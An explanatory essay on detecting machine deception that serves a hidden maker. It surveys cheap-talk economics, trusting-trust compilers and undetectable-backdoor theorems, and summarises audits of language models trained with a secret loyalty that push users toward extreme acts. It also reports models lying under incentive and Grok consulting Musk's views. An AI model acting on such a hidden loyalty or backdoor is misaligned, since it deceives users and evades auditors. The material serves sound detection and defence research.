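# Can a robot's deception on behalf of its makers be detected when the makers are unknown?

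## What the question asks

Robotic deception is the use of a machine's words, appearance or behaviour to give people a false impression that serves some further purpose. The subject is as old as artificial intelligence. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, which tests whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. The term "robot" can now cover embodied machines, chatbots and software agents that act for people online, and any of them can mislead a user because doing so profits the company behind it. Users who do not know who built the machine, or what its builders want, cannot start by asking what the company stands to gain from misleading them.

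A household repair robot with no maker's name on it examines a washing machine that will not drain and tells the owner that the pump needs replacing. The robot's maker may sell pumps, take a commission from a firm that does, or have no financial interest in pumps. The owner has to decide whether to pay for a new pump without knowing which is true.

### Three questions about one pump

People easily confuse three questions about the robot's statement: whether it is false, whether the robot internally represents it as false, and who gains if the owner believes it.

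A second repairer can find out whether the statement is false by taking the pump out and testing it, without knowing who made the robot or how it works inside. Finding out whether the robot represents the statement as false takes different evidence, such as its diagnostic log. If the log records the pump as sound while the robot tells the owner on its screen to replace it, the robot has presented as true something that it represents as false. Anyone who can read the log can establish this without touching the pump, and it would hold even if the pump turned out to be broken because of a fault the sensors missed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a similar case from a story by Jean-Paul Sartre. A prisoner, meaning to mislead his interrogators, tells them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be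 there. On the traditional definition the prisoner lied, although what he said was true.

Contracts and ownership determine who gains from a robot's statement, but not whether the statement is true. If a robot says a pump needs replacing, a maker that sells pumps will profit from the replacement whether or not the owner needs it.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots, in a way that separates falsity from dishonesty. They first put a model in a situation that gave it a reason to misstate a fact, such as drafting a press statement. Then they asked it about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treated a consistent answer as its "belief". A model was accurate if its belief matched the fact, and honest if its statement matched its belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power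 were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Newer models have since replaced these, but the result shows that accuracy can rise while honesty falls. Testers can measure both without knowing who made the model. To test honesty, however, they must supply a reason to lie, and a tester who does not know whom a machine serves may never think of the relevant one.

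### Lies, deception and the parties involved

Philosophers have no universally accepted definition of lying. The most common one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is telling another person something one believes to be false, intending them to believe it. This is hard to apply to machines because people disagree about whether machines have beliefs and intentions. A workable definition that doesn't assume they do is that a machine lies when it makes a statement that it internally represents as false but presents as true.

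Deception is broader than lying. It means intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, whether through lies, omissions or misleading truths. The repair robot might correctly tell the owner that a new pump will get the washing machine running again, but leave out that cleaning the filter would do the same. That isn't a lie on the traditional definition, but an owner who concludes that only a new pump will help has a false belief that the wording was meant to produce. Unlike lying, deception has to succeed, so a lie that nobody believes doesn't count as deception.

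The words "by design" are contested. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that deception needs no intention and should be judged by looking at the person deceived. Their example is Paro, a furry robot seal used in care homes to comfort older people. Its manufacturer wanted a therapeutic object that would remind people of a pet, but some users have the illusion that it has feelings, which Sharkey and Sharkey count as deception. They also cite camouflaged moths, which mislead predators without intending to. This position is reasonable for the owner of the washing machine, since a needless pump costs the same whatever anyone intended. But it puts parts fraud and a badly calibrated sensor in the same class, and a question about deception on behalf of makers has to distinguish them.

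Keeping design in the definition means that a maker can deceive through a machine that does not lie. Suppose the manufacturer sets the threshold for wear so low that the robot's diagnosis classes half-worn pumps as failed. The log and the screen then agree, so comparing them does not reveal the deception. According to the encyclopedia, people can lie to one another through things that are not persons, as when someone enters false answers at a cash machine. On that reading, the manufacturer is the liar here. To expose the scheme, someone would have to test the pump or examine how the diagnosis works.

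The maker is whoever designed, programmed or trained the robot. The operator is whoever runs or deploys it, perhaps a landlord or a repair chain. The principal is the person or body whose interests the robot serves. This can be the maker, the operator, the user or an outsider, such as a pump manufacturer that bribed a programmer.

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) say a model has a "secret loyalty" if it advances a particular principal's interests without anyone disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. In the stricter sense that matters for makers, someone put the disposition there on purpose. The definition requires secrecy, so it excludes a repair robot whose manual states that it recommends only its maker's parts. That loyalty is open, and buyers and regulators can respond to it.

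A secret loyalty may appear only in certain circumstances, which are called its activation condition. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage users towards extreme acts that would favour one politician, but only when the user had already expressed extreme views that would help that politician. The models were meant to behave as ordinary assistants with everyone else. Similarly, a repair robot could recommend unnecessary pumps only after the warranty had run out. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the work by Kwon and colleagues, distinguishes loyalties by how widely they activate and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. They range from a single fixed action triggered by a password to a model looking in every conversation for any opportunity to help its principal.

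### Danaher's three kinds of robotic deception

In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher John Danaher sorts robotic deception by what the misleading signal is about. By his definition, a robot deceives when it uses a signal that violates the expectations people normally attach to it, and doing so serves an "ulterior end" of the robot or some third party.

External state deception is deception about the world outside the robot. Danaher's example is a medical robot that misleads patients about their health to tempt them into unnecessary treatment, a more serious version of the washing-machine pump example. Danaher sees nothing philosophically new in this, since the rules for a lying doctor also apply to the robot.

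Superficial state deception occurs when a robot suggests that it has a capacity or inner state that it lacks, such as affection for its owner. Danaher thinks most such cases are not deception at all. He argues that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's inner states, whether human or robot, so a robot that consistently behaves as if it cares gives people adequate grounds for treating the care as real. Inconsistent behaviour would remove those grounds, so Danaher's account also counts a companion robot as a false friend if it professes affection but acts against its owner's interests.

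Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or state that the robot does have. In the standard example, which Danaher takes from the legal scholar Margot Kaminski and colleagues, a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera goes on recording. Danaher calls this betrayal, borrowing from the philosopher Avishai Margalit. Margalit distinguishes thin relations, such as a market exchange, from thick ones, such as friendship and family, which carry duties of loyalty. In his account, a betrayer typically undermines a thick relation for the sake of a third party. A companion robot that builds up a shared history with its user and secretly reports to a company closely fits this pattern. Danaher also considers the reply that the robot owes loyalty to the manufacturer, but rejects it because the robot's shared history is with the user, not the manufacturer.

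The argument depends on robots being capable of thick relations in the first place, and Margalit suggests that only humans are. Danaher answers that manufacturers who sell robots as friends and carers should not escape the duties of those roles because the product is a machine. That is persuasive for companions and much less so for a repair robot, which probably belongs with Danaher's own examples of thin relations, the self-driving car and the robot barista. If the repair robot lies about a pump, fraud describes the wrong better than betrayal does. (Members of the public also judge the kinds differently, accepting some lies about the world that spare people pain, as *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) reports.)

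The kinds of deception differ in how they can be detected, which Danaher's ethical argument does not cover. The owner can check a claim about a pump, but a hidden camera comes with no claim to check, so the user has to suspect it before looking for it.

### Where a loyalty can sit, and how to test for it

Chatbots, many software agents and some robots run on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly computing which word or fragment is likely to come next. Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the computation runs. The system prompt is text that the operator places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user, to give the model a role and instructions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes one group of MASK's tests in which the system prompt privately gives the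 model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something different. A maker can therefore train a loyalty into the weights, and an operator who had no part in the training can write one into the system prompt. A black-box test uses only the machine's inputs and outputs, while a white-box test also examines the program, the weights or the internal activity.

Either sort of test can be part of an audit, a structured examination by someone outside the maker's product team. Auditors often use a matched control, meaning they repeat a test with one thing changed. For example, they might show the repair robot the same worn pump twice, changing only the name of the firm that would supply the replacement, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

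Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can LLMs Lie?* that outputs alone are not enough to detect deception, because a carefully made lie can look exactly like a truthful answer. This is right for a single answer, but less clearly so when a robot has given a thousand answers about a thousand pumps and someone has also tested the pumps.

### Errors, kind lies and lies of the machine's own

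Many machine errors serve nobody. Huan and colleagues distinguish lying from hallucination, in which a model produces a falsehood for no purpose. The repair robot's equivalent of hallucination is a faulty sensor. Unless the fault is biased in one direction, the sensor should sometimes report broken pumps as sound as well as sound pumps as broken, so the direction of the mistakes is some evidence of their cause.

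Other deceptions benefit the person deceived. Sharkey and Sharkey mention placebos, white lies and robot pets that relieve the distress of people with dementia. In such cases the user is, or is supposed to be, the principal. Sharkey and Sharkey also pass on the warning that a company could use people's bonds with a robot to sell them its products. A comforting robot looks much the same from the outside whether it serves the user or the company, at least until it recommends a product.

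A machine can also arrive at deception by itself. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* separates the origin of a hidden motive from its content. An employee can deliberately plant a loyalty to themselves by tampering with a model's training data. A model can also develop a drive for self-preservation during training, which nobody planted and which serves no human principal. Loyalties to a person can arise by accident too. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, and xAI acknowledged the behaviour as unintended, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. Origin matters to an investigator because someone who plants a loyalty may leave traces in logs and training data, while a motive that arises by accident has no culprit.

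Some cases are hard to sort this way. Huan and colleagues studied a model whose system prompt made it a salesperson and told it to sell a product at any cost, but nobody told it to lie. If it lies, it has chosen that method itself, but the operator still benefits from the sale and should have foreseen that "at any cost" might lead to lying.

### Whom does the robot serve?

Woodrow Hartzog, a legal scholar who works on consumer protection, thinks the key question is "whom does the robot serve". In Stanford CIS's *These are the ways robots deceive us*, Hartzog argues that home robots will learn in detail what appeals to their owners and which biases make them easy to exploit. Whether the robots serve their buyers then depends on the company's business model, particularly whether it makes money by exploiting those buyers or selling their data.

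Hartzog (2015), in *Unfair and Deceptive Robots*, imagines a future vacuum cleaner called Rocco, with a cute face and a voice, which lives with a family for years. One day it coughs and tells its owner that it will die without a software upgrade. The owner may find this hard to resist but can at least see who profits. Hartzog also observes that people often trust a robot because of its maker's reputation. When the maker is unknown, they lose that reason for trust, though not always in the same way.

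The maker may be anonymous, as with the repair robot. Bots on the dating app Tinder, another of Hartzog's examples, posed as users and steered their matches towards a mobile game. The people they deceived did not know who ran the bots, but the link to the game at least suggested that someone stood to gain from promoting it.

The machine may instead carry a name that is only a front. The owner can't learn from a shop's badge on the repair robot which firm wrote the diagnostic software, or who pays that firm. Danaher compares this to Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Roxane falls in love with Christian because of letters that Cyrano wrote. He proposes that we ask of any robot whose motives its signals really serve. A front is arguably worse for the user than anonymity, because it encourages the user to rely on someone else's reputation.

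The maker may also be known while its purposes are hidden. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* considers a chief executive who directs a company's AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal, without any other human knowing. The company's name on the product would be correct but would not identify the principal, who is one person inside the company.

People who look for a hidden loyalty also differ in how much they know. Lamerton and Roger compared audits at five levels of knowledge, from knowing only that models can have hidden objectives to knowing the principal and the activation condition in full. Someone who can't name the principal but has a list of suspects falls between those extremes. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that the list of plausible principals for an AI model is finite and mostly knowable in advance.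 The owner of the washing machine likewise can't name the robot's maker but can find out which firms sell pumps.

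## What theory says can be inferred and found

Knowing which firms sell pumps helps the owner only if an adviser's interests change what its advice is worth. Economists have studied this since the early 1980s, using models in which a well-informed sender advises a receiver whose decision affects them both. Computer scientists have studied what an inspector can establish by examining a program or a trained model. Neither group had repair robots in mind, but their results apply to them fairly directly, even when nobody knows the maker.

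### Advice from a robot with a known interest

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled advice from a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's. They found that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the sender divides the possible truths into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

In the standard example, the wear on a pump is a number between 0 (new) and 1 (useless), with every value equally likely. The owner chooses how much to spend on the repair, on the same scale, and wants spending to equal wear. The robot's maker wants spending to equal wear plus b, where b is the maker's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between actual spending and the spending it wanted. The owner knows b but cannot check the pump.

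With a bias of 0.1, the owner can't trust exact reports. If the owner believed the robot's figure, the robot would report 0.5 for a pump with wear of 0.4, and the maker would get the spending it wanted. An owner who expected this would subtract 0.1, the robot would then add 0.2, and so on without end.

Vague reports can remain truthful because exaggerating would push the owner's spending too far above what the maker wants. Suppose the robot says only "light wear" below 0.3 and "heavy wear" above it. The owner spends the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 for light wear and 0.65 for heavy. If the true wear is 0.2, the maker wants spending of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the robot does best by truthfully saying "light". The dividing line falls at 0.3 because the maker then wants spending of 0.4, halfway between 0.15 and 0.65.

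In this example, at most N different messages can survive, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

| Bias b | Most messages that can survive |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 |

A robot with only one message gives the same report whatever the state of the pump, so the owner learns nothing. With a bias of 0.1, two messages cut the owner's expected loss by 63% compared with having no advice. Crawford and Sobel also proved more generally that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided they settle on the most informative equilibrium. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

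Nobody in this example is deceived, because the owner knows the bias, allows for it, and is right on average about what "heavy wear" means. The owner does lose detail. The robot can deceive the owner only if the owner underestimates the bias, either by failing to reason this way, as real people often do, or by not knowing who profits.

### Advice from a robot with an unknown interest

Now suppose parts need replacing in 30% of visits. One robot in five is biased and always says "replace", while the others always tell the truth. The owner knows these figures but can't tell which kind of robot has come to the house.

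Of 1,000 visits, biased robots make 200 and say "replace" every time, although only 60 of those parts need replacing. Truthful robots make the other 800 and say "replace" in 240 of them. Owners therefore hear "replace" 440 times, and it is right 300 times, or 68%. The warning would always be right if it came from a robot known to be truthful, but only 30% of the time if it came from one known to be biased, which is no better than the owner could have guessed without a robot. This uncertainty also hurts honest makers, because owners have reason to treat their robots' warnings as only 68% reliable.

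An owner who has the part tested and finds that it did need replacing has no more reason to trust the robot than before. Both kinds of robot say "replace" when the part is worn, so biased robots made 60 of the 300 visits in which "replace" was right. That is 20%, the same as their share of all robots. The two kinds differ only when the part is sound, because a truthful robot then says "sound" and a biased robot never does. In this example, a single "sound" therefore proves that the robot is unbiased.

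The owner can also find evidence of bias without testing any parts. A robot that says "replace" on three unrelated visits in a row has a 90% chance of being biased, because a truthful robot would do so only 2.7% of the time. The owner can calculate this without knowing anything about the maker, but needs to know how often parts really fail.

Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, found a similar asymmetry in a model of financial analysts. Investors in the model do not know whether an analyst wants to inform them or has some other incentive, and any such uncertainty prevents the analyst from revealing everything. Under certain conditions, an honest analyst can credibly give bad news about a share but never good news. "Replace" corresponds to the good news here, since a biased robot would say it anyway.

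A robot that always says "replace" is a crude cheat. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considered advisers who deal with the same person repeatedly and whose motives are uncertain. Such advisers can show that they are reliable only through their actions, so even one with bad motives has reason to build a reputation by giving accurate advice for a while. It may later benefit from using that reputation to mislead.

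The repair robot's maker might earn £10 from each honest visit and £200 from selling a motor that nobody needs, but lose the customer after that sale. Honesty then earns more than the lie if 30 visits are still to come (£300), but less if only 10 are (£100). A robot designed this way would give accurate advice for years and then recommend an unnecessary motor near the end of the washing machine's life. It would also say "sound" often enough to pass the test that caught the cruder robot. A good record on filters and hoses is therefore weak evidence about a recommendation that costs twenty times as much. An anonymous maker probably has even less to lose, since it can return under another name.

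### When disclosing a bias hurts

The owner is not always better off knowing the robot's bias. Knowing it would help in the example with truthful and biased robots, because the owner could follow the truthful ones and ignore the rest. But Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compared advice from experts who must disclose their bias with advice from experts who need not, and found that in many scenarios both sides can do better without disclosure.

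For example, suppose wear is measured from 0 to 1. Half the robots work for pump sellers and have a bias of 0.3, while the other half work for an insurer that pays for repairs and have a bias of −0.3. If owners know which robot they have, either bias is too large for the robot's messages to convey any information. If they don't know, the robots can send two messages that are imprecise but informative. Owners spend 0.34 when they hear "light wear" and 0.66 when they hear "heavy wear". The pump seller's robot says "heavy" whenever wear is above 0.2, and the insurer's robot says it only when wear is above 0.8. The owner's expected loss is 31% lower than with disclosure, and each robot's principal is better off too.

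This effect depends on the biases being opposed, so it would not occur in a market where every robot's hidden principal sells parts.

Disclosing a small bias can also leave the decision-maker worse off when the robot has to show evidence. In what *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* calls "verifiable disclosure", an adviser can withhold information but cannot lie. A repair robot that has to support its diagnosis with a photograph of the worn part is closer to this case than to one where its claims cannot be checked. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) examines experts of this kind who sometimes have no evidence to show. An owner who knows that the robot favours replacement will take a missing photograph as a sign that the pump is fine. If the photograph is missing because the camera failed, the owner may turn down a repair that was needed. An owner who did not know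 about the bias would have read less into the missing photograph.

All these models assume that people know how common each bias is and draw the right conclusions from what they hear. A household that has never thought about who profits from pumps doesn't fit that assumption, so the case for telling it who does is stronger than these results suggest.

### How many checks it takes

A tester can avoid the problem of motives by checking the robot's statements against the actual condition of the parts. If a share p of visits includes a false statement and the tester checks n visits at random, the chance of missing every false statement is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the tester needs ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) checks, rounded up. The numbers below assume that the parts are sound in 70% of visits.

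| When the robot lies | Share of visits with a lie | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever the part is sound | 70% | 3 |
| In 5% of the visits where the part is sound | 3.5% | 85 |
| In one visit per thousand | 0.1% | 2,995 |

A tester who knows the maker's interest has less to check. If the maker sells parts, only the robot's recommendations to replace a part are worth checking. That reduces the number of parts the second repairer has to test from 85 to 28 in the middle case and from 2,995 to 901 in the last one, though the robot still has to make roughly as many visits.

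Staging the right case can save far more testing. Suppose the robot lies once in a thousand visits because it lies only when the warranty has just run out and the machine contains a rival's pump. A tester who suspects this can set up a washing machine with a sound pump in those circumstances, and one visit is enough. A tester with no idea of the maker's interest has to guess which circumstances matter. Ten yes-or-no features of a visit give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Lamerton and Roger's audits used five levels of knowledge to measure this kind of advantage on real models.

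Counting recommendations is a poor substitute for testing the parts when lies are infrequent. A robot that lies in 5% of the visits where the part is sound recommends replacing it in 33.5% of all visits instead of 30%. Telling those two rates apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes roughly 1,900 visits.

Finding a false statement also doesn't show why the robot made it. Suppose that 20% of robots wrongly say "replace" for 5% of sound parts because their makers want sales, and the rest do so for 2% of sound parts because their sensors are imperfect. A single false "replace" raises the chance that the robot is biased from 20% to only 38%. A second, about another sound part, raises it to 61%. Even a long run of such errors would show only that they favour someone who sells parts, without identifying the principal.

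### What reading the code can establish

Reading the robot's program may not reveal a hidden instruction, even if testing its statements would take thousands of visits. Programmers write readable source code, which a program called a compiler translates into the form that a computer runs. Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), showed that a compiler can secretly alter every copy of a login program it translates so that an intruder can get in. The compiler can also pass on this behaviour when it translates a clean copy of its own source code, so the source code of neither program would reveal it.

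Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." A maker could publish honest source code for a repair robot, and independent experts could approve every line, while the robot ran something else. Thompson added that the same trick could be hidden at a lower level, even in the instructions built into a processor, where it would be even harder to detect. He suggested considering whether one trusts the people who wrote the software, but an owner who doesn't know who they are can't do that.

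David Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) describes a way to check a compiler without trusting whoever wrote it. The tester uses a second, independent compiler to compile the source code of the suspect compiler's parent (the compiler that supposedly produced it). The tester then uses the result to compile the suspect compiler's own source code, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. If the two are identical and certain assumptions hold, the suspect compiler matches its published source code and has nothing hidden in it.

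The assumptions are demanding but can be met. The tester needs the source code, and the compilation must give the same result every time. The independent compiler must handle the same programming language, and it may contain malicious code as long as none of it affects the test. Wheeler proved the method correct and tried it on four compilers, including one with a planted attack and the widely used GCC.

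GCC at first failed the test for an innocent reason. Contrary to its documentation, its build process copied one library from an earlier stage instead of rebuilding it, and this took a long time to discover. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack. A match shows only that the program corresponds to its source code, which may itself contain the deception. If the repair robot's published code openly classes half-worn pumps as failed, the robot will pass the test and still sell unnecessary pumps. Someone still has to read the source code, but after a match they can trust that it describes the program being run.

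Thompson's lecture also helped inspire the reproducible builds movement, which aims for anyone who compiles the same source code to get exactly the same program. According to *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025), Bitcoin Core's developers adopted the practice in 2011 so that nobody could secretly alter the distributed program to steal users' money. Outsiders can check such a program without knowing its makers' motives.

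These methods work less well for robots that run on language models, because no readable source code states what a model's weights are supposed to do. McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, argues that this makes language models harder to inspect than compilers, and proposes comparing the outputs of several models to find suspicious differences. An owner could do something similar by asking robots of several brands about the same pump. The comparison is useful only if the robots don't share a hidden loyalty, and an owner who doesn't know who made them can't rule out that two brands run the same model.

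### Backdoors that no practical test can find

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently when it receives a particular kind of input, called a trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a dishonest maker could plant one that no customer could detect. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, and it sells this service to applicants. The bank can test the model's accuracy on a random sample of applications, but this will miss behaviour that appears only on very rare inputs.

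"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves separate results for black-box testers, who can only query a model, and white-box testers, who can also inspect its internals. The black-box result applies to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and covers every training procedure. It assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, a maker can plant a backdoor such that no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

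The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for certain simple networks with one hidden layer (a single stage of computation between input and output), even a tester with all the weights and training data cannot efficiently tell whether the model has a backdoor. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. For another, it relies on a different problem that researchers believe to be hard. Both results apply only to testers with limited computing power, since a tester with unlimited power could in principle succeed.

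In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended white-box undetectability to a class of networks with many layers and to testers with unlimited computing power. The result holds when the first layer is random and fixed, the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

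The 2022 proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues are narrower than their conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. Their white-box results require a structure that today's language models lack, so those results do not rule out finding a backdoor in a language model by examining its weights. In their black-box construction, they did not try to hide the added mechanism from someone who reads the weights. That person might see that something was there but still could not find an input that triggers it.

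An undetectable backdoor is also of limited use to a dishonest maker, because the altered model has to behave like an honest one on nearly all ordinary inputs. Otherwise a simple accuracy test would expose it. A maker that wants to sell thousands of needless pumps has to mislead thousands of ordinary owners, and a second repairer can discover any of those lies by testing the pump. The theorems are more worrying when a maker needs only a few lies at chosen moments.

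If a robot lies only when it receives a secret signal, staged visits will never reveal the lying, because the tester cannot produce the signal. Checks on parts from real visits still can, because any owner the robot misleads has a working pump that someone can test. The number of checks needed depends on how often the maker sends the signal. If the maker sends it on one visit in a thousand, the number is again 2,995.

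### Recovering the trigger

Later work shows that a defender's prospects depend on how the backdoor got into the model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied backdoors that makers install through training examples, the dominant method in research on language models. The maker labels some examples as triggers, and the model learns from them when to misbehave. Kaneko argues that if a model can learn the hidden rule this way, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it through the same training, so makers cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

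This doesn't contradict the 2022 theorems, because in those the maker plants the backdoor by other means, such as manipulating the random numbers used in training. Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the hidden rule was learnable, the maker's and the defender's success rose together, and when it was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance. No arrangement produced a working backdoor that the defender could not reconstruct.

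The result is less helpful to someone who doesn't know whom a machine serves. The defender needs representative examples of the trigger, and access to the weights does not provide them. In the washing-machine case, an investigator would first need examples of visits in which the robot lied and visits in which it didn't. With enough of both, the investigator could work out that the robot lies after warranties expire, which might suggest who profits. But the investigator has to catch the first lies some other way. Kaneko also assumes that the defender knows the maker's training procedure, apart from the hidden rule, which is unlikely when the maker is anonymous. A defender can use a general learning method instead, but the guarantee then covers only rules that such a method can learn efficiently.

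In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) gave the defender the narrower task of deciding whether one particular input triggers a backdoor. This is close to what the owner needs to know, since the owner cares more about this pump than about the robot's general character. They showed that an efficient defence exists whenever the original model comes from a class that a defender could efficiently learn from examples, but that, given certain cryptographic assumptions, none exists for general computer circuits of realistic size.

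The positive result depends on the trigger being random. If the attacker can choose the trigger, the altered model can be indistinguishable from an honest one that happens to give the same answer. A maker with something to sell would choose its triggers carefully, so the result does not cover the case that worries the owner most.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner may not need to know whether a backdoor exists if there is a way to make it harmless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to hand-washing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

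One example is a program that is supposed to add and subtract numbers (in arithmetic that wraps round like a clock) but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add two numbers safely, the user picks a random number and has the program add it to one of them, subtract it from the other, and add the results. The random number cancels out, so the total should be the same. The program's three calculations are on what look like random inputs, and all three are correct about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this many times with different random numbers, the most common answer will almost certainly be right, even if the program always gets the original sum wrong.

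The same approach can remove backdoors from some trained models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it works when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, or to one of a class of functions that includes small decision trees. The user needs to know roughly what form the function takes and to confirm with a modest random sample that the model is accurate on average. The user doesn't need to see the weights, and the proof holds whether or not the maker is honest.

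Suppose a pump's remaining life is close to a linear function of three readings, such as vibration, temperature and electric current, and that each reading is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. The owner can ask the robot about other, randomly chosen sets of readings and calculate from those answers what it should have said about this pump, so a lie aimed at this owner has no effect. But if the robot is normally accurate to within a day, the basic version of the method guarantees an answer only to within 60 days. A refined version does better when the errors in the underlying data are harmless noise.

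Simpler remedies have known weaknesses. A buyer might train the model a little further to try to disrupt whatever the maker put there, but in 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a maker can build any network so that the standard method of further training leaves it unchanged. Adding random noise to the inputs can stop a backdoor that depends on tiny alterations to them, but only if the defender knows roughly how large those alterations are. The buyer could also demand proof that the maker followed an agreed training procedure, but that proof would have to cover the random numbers as well as the data, and it would be little help to a buyer who depends on the maker to design the procedure.

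Removal without detection has so far worked only where the truth has a simple mathematical form. A pump's remaining life might qualify, but advice in ordinary conversation almost certainly does not. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the method could work for broader kinds of real-world data.

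## Audits with and without knowledge of whom the machine serves

Nobody can yet neutralize a hidden loyalty in ordinary conversation without first finding it. To test how well auditors can find one, researchers plant a loyalty in a language model and give the model to auditors with varying knowledge of what they are looking for. The researchers know what they planted, so they can tell when an auditor has found it.

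Lamerton and Roger ran the most direct test of this kind. They planted a loyalty to one politician in three Qwen-2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. In test conversations that met the activation condition, each model encouraged the user's extreme plans about 70% of the time. The rate was at most 2.5% when the user had no extreme views or held them against the politician, and at most 1% when the views favoured a different politician.

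### Questioning the model

Lamerton and Roger questioned the models in five ways. They asked outright about the loyalty. They wrote the first words of the model's answer, so it had to finish a sentence about whom it served, and they did the same with what looked like its private notes. They removed the chat format and had the model continue a text about an assistant with a secret loyalty. They also let the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. They ran each technique's ten prompts three times, which gave 30 answers for every combination of model, technique and level of knowledge.

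The table pools the five techniques, so each figure is the share of 150 answers that revealed the loyalty.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The activation condition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The principal | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| The principal and the activation condition | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

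When auditors knew only whom the model served, their most successful technique was to ask the model directly. Five of the 30 answers (17%) from the 7-billion-parameter model revealed the loyalty.

The third row contains zeros because auditors who knew the activation condition still couldn't set it up without the politician's name. The condition was that the user's extreme views would help that particular politician. A condition such as an expired warranty would be easier to set up, because it doesn't depend on who sells the pumps.

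If the 17% rate held steady, an auditor who asked 17 times would have a 95% chance of getting at least one revealing answer. Recognising that answer is harder, because models under leading questions often make up hidden loyalties. Lamerton and Roger therefore counted an answer only if it named the politician, the kind of user and the encouragement of extreme acts. They used another AI model to screen the answers, then checked its decisions by hand and found that only 71 of the 106 answers it had flagged were genuine. An auditor who knows only the principal doesn't have these details to check answers against, and would have to test each claimed loyalty by setting up the circumstances described and seeing what the model does.

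### What untrained models do

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an open-source program from the AI company Anthropic in which one AI model invents scenarios and holds long conversations with another. They ran it 20 times for each model at each level of knowledge. At the first four levels, the loyal models' scores barely differed from those of the original Qwen models.

With full knowledge, Petri played one of the politician's supporters, who was frustrated and ready to do something drastic. The loyal behaviour appeared in 40% of conversations with the smallest model, 50% with the middle one and 40% with the largest. But the original version of the smallest model, before any loyalty training, gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. It seems to have simply gone along with extreme requests. An auditor who saw only the smallest model's 40% might have accused the trained model, even though it was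 less compliant than the original.

Matched controls help with this problem. Lamerton and Roger repeated the full-knowledge audit of the 7-billion-weight model with four other politicians' names in place of the right one. The planted politician stood out on three of Petri's four scoring scales. When they made the same swaps in direct questioning, 18% of 50 answers revealed a loyalty to the planted politician, compared with 4% to 8% for the others. But when the auditor knew the principal and not the activation condition, swapping the names in Petri's audits made no clear difference, because the model showed the behaviour too rarely for any politician to allow a comparison.

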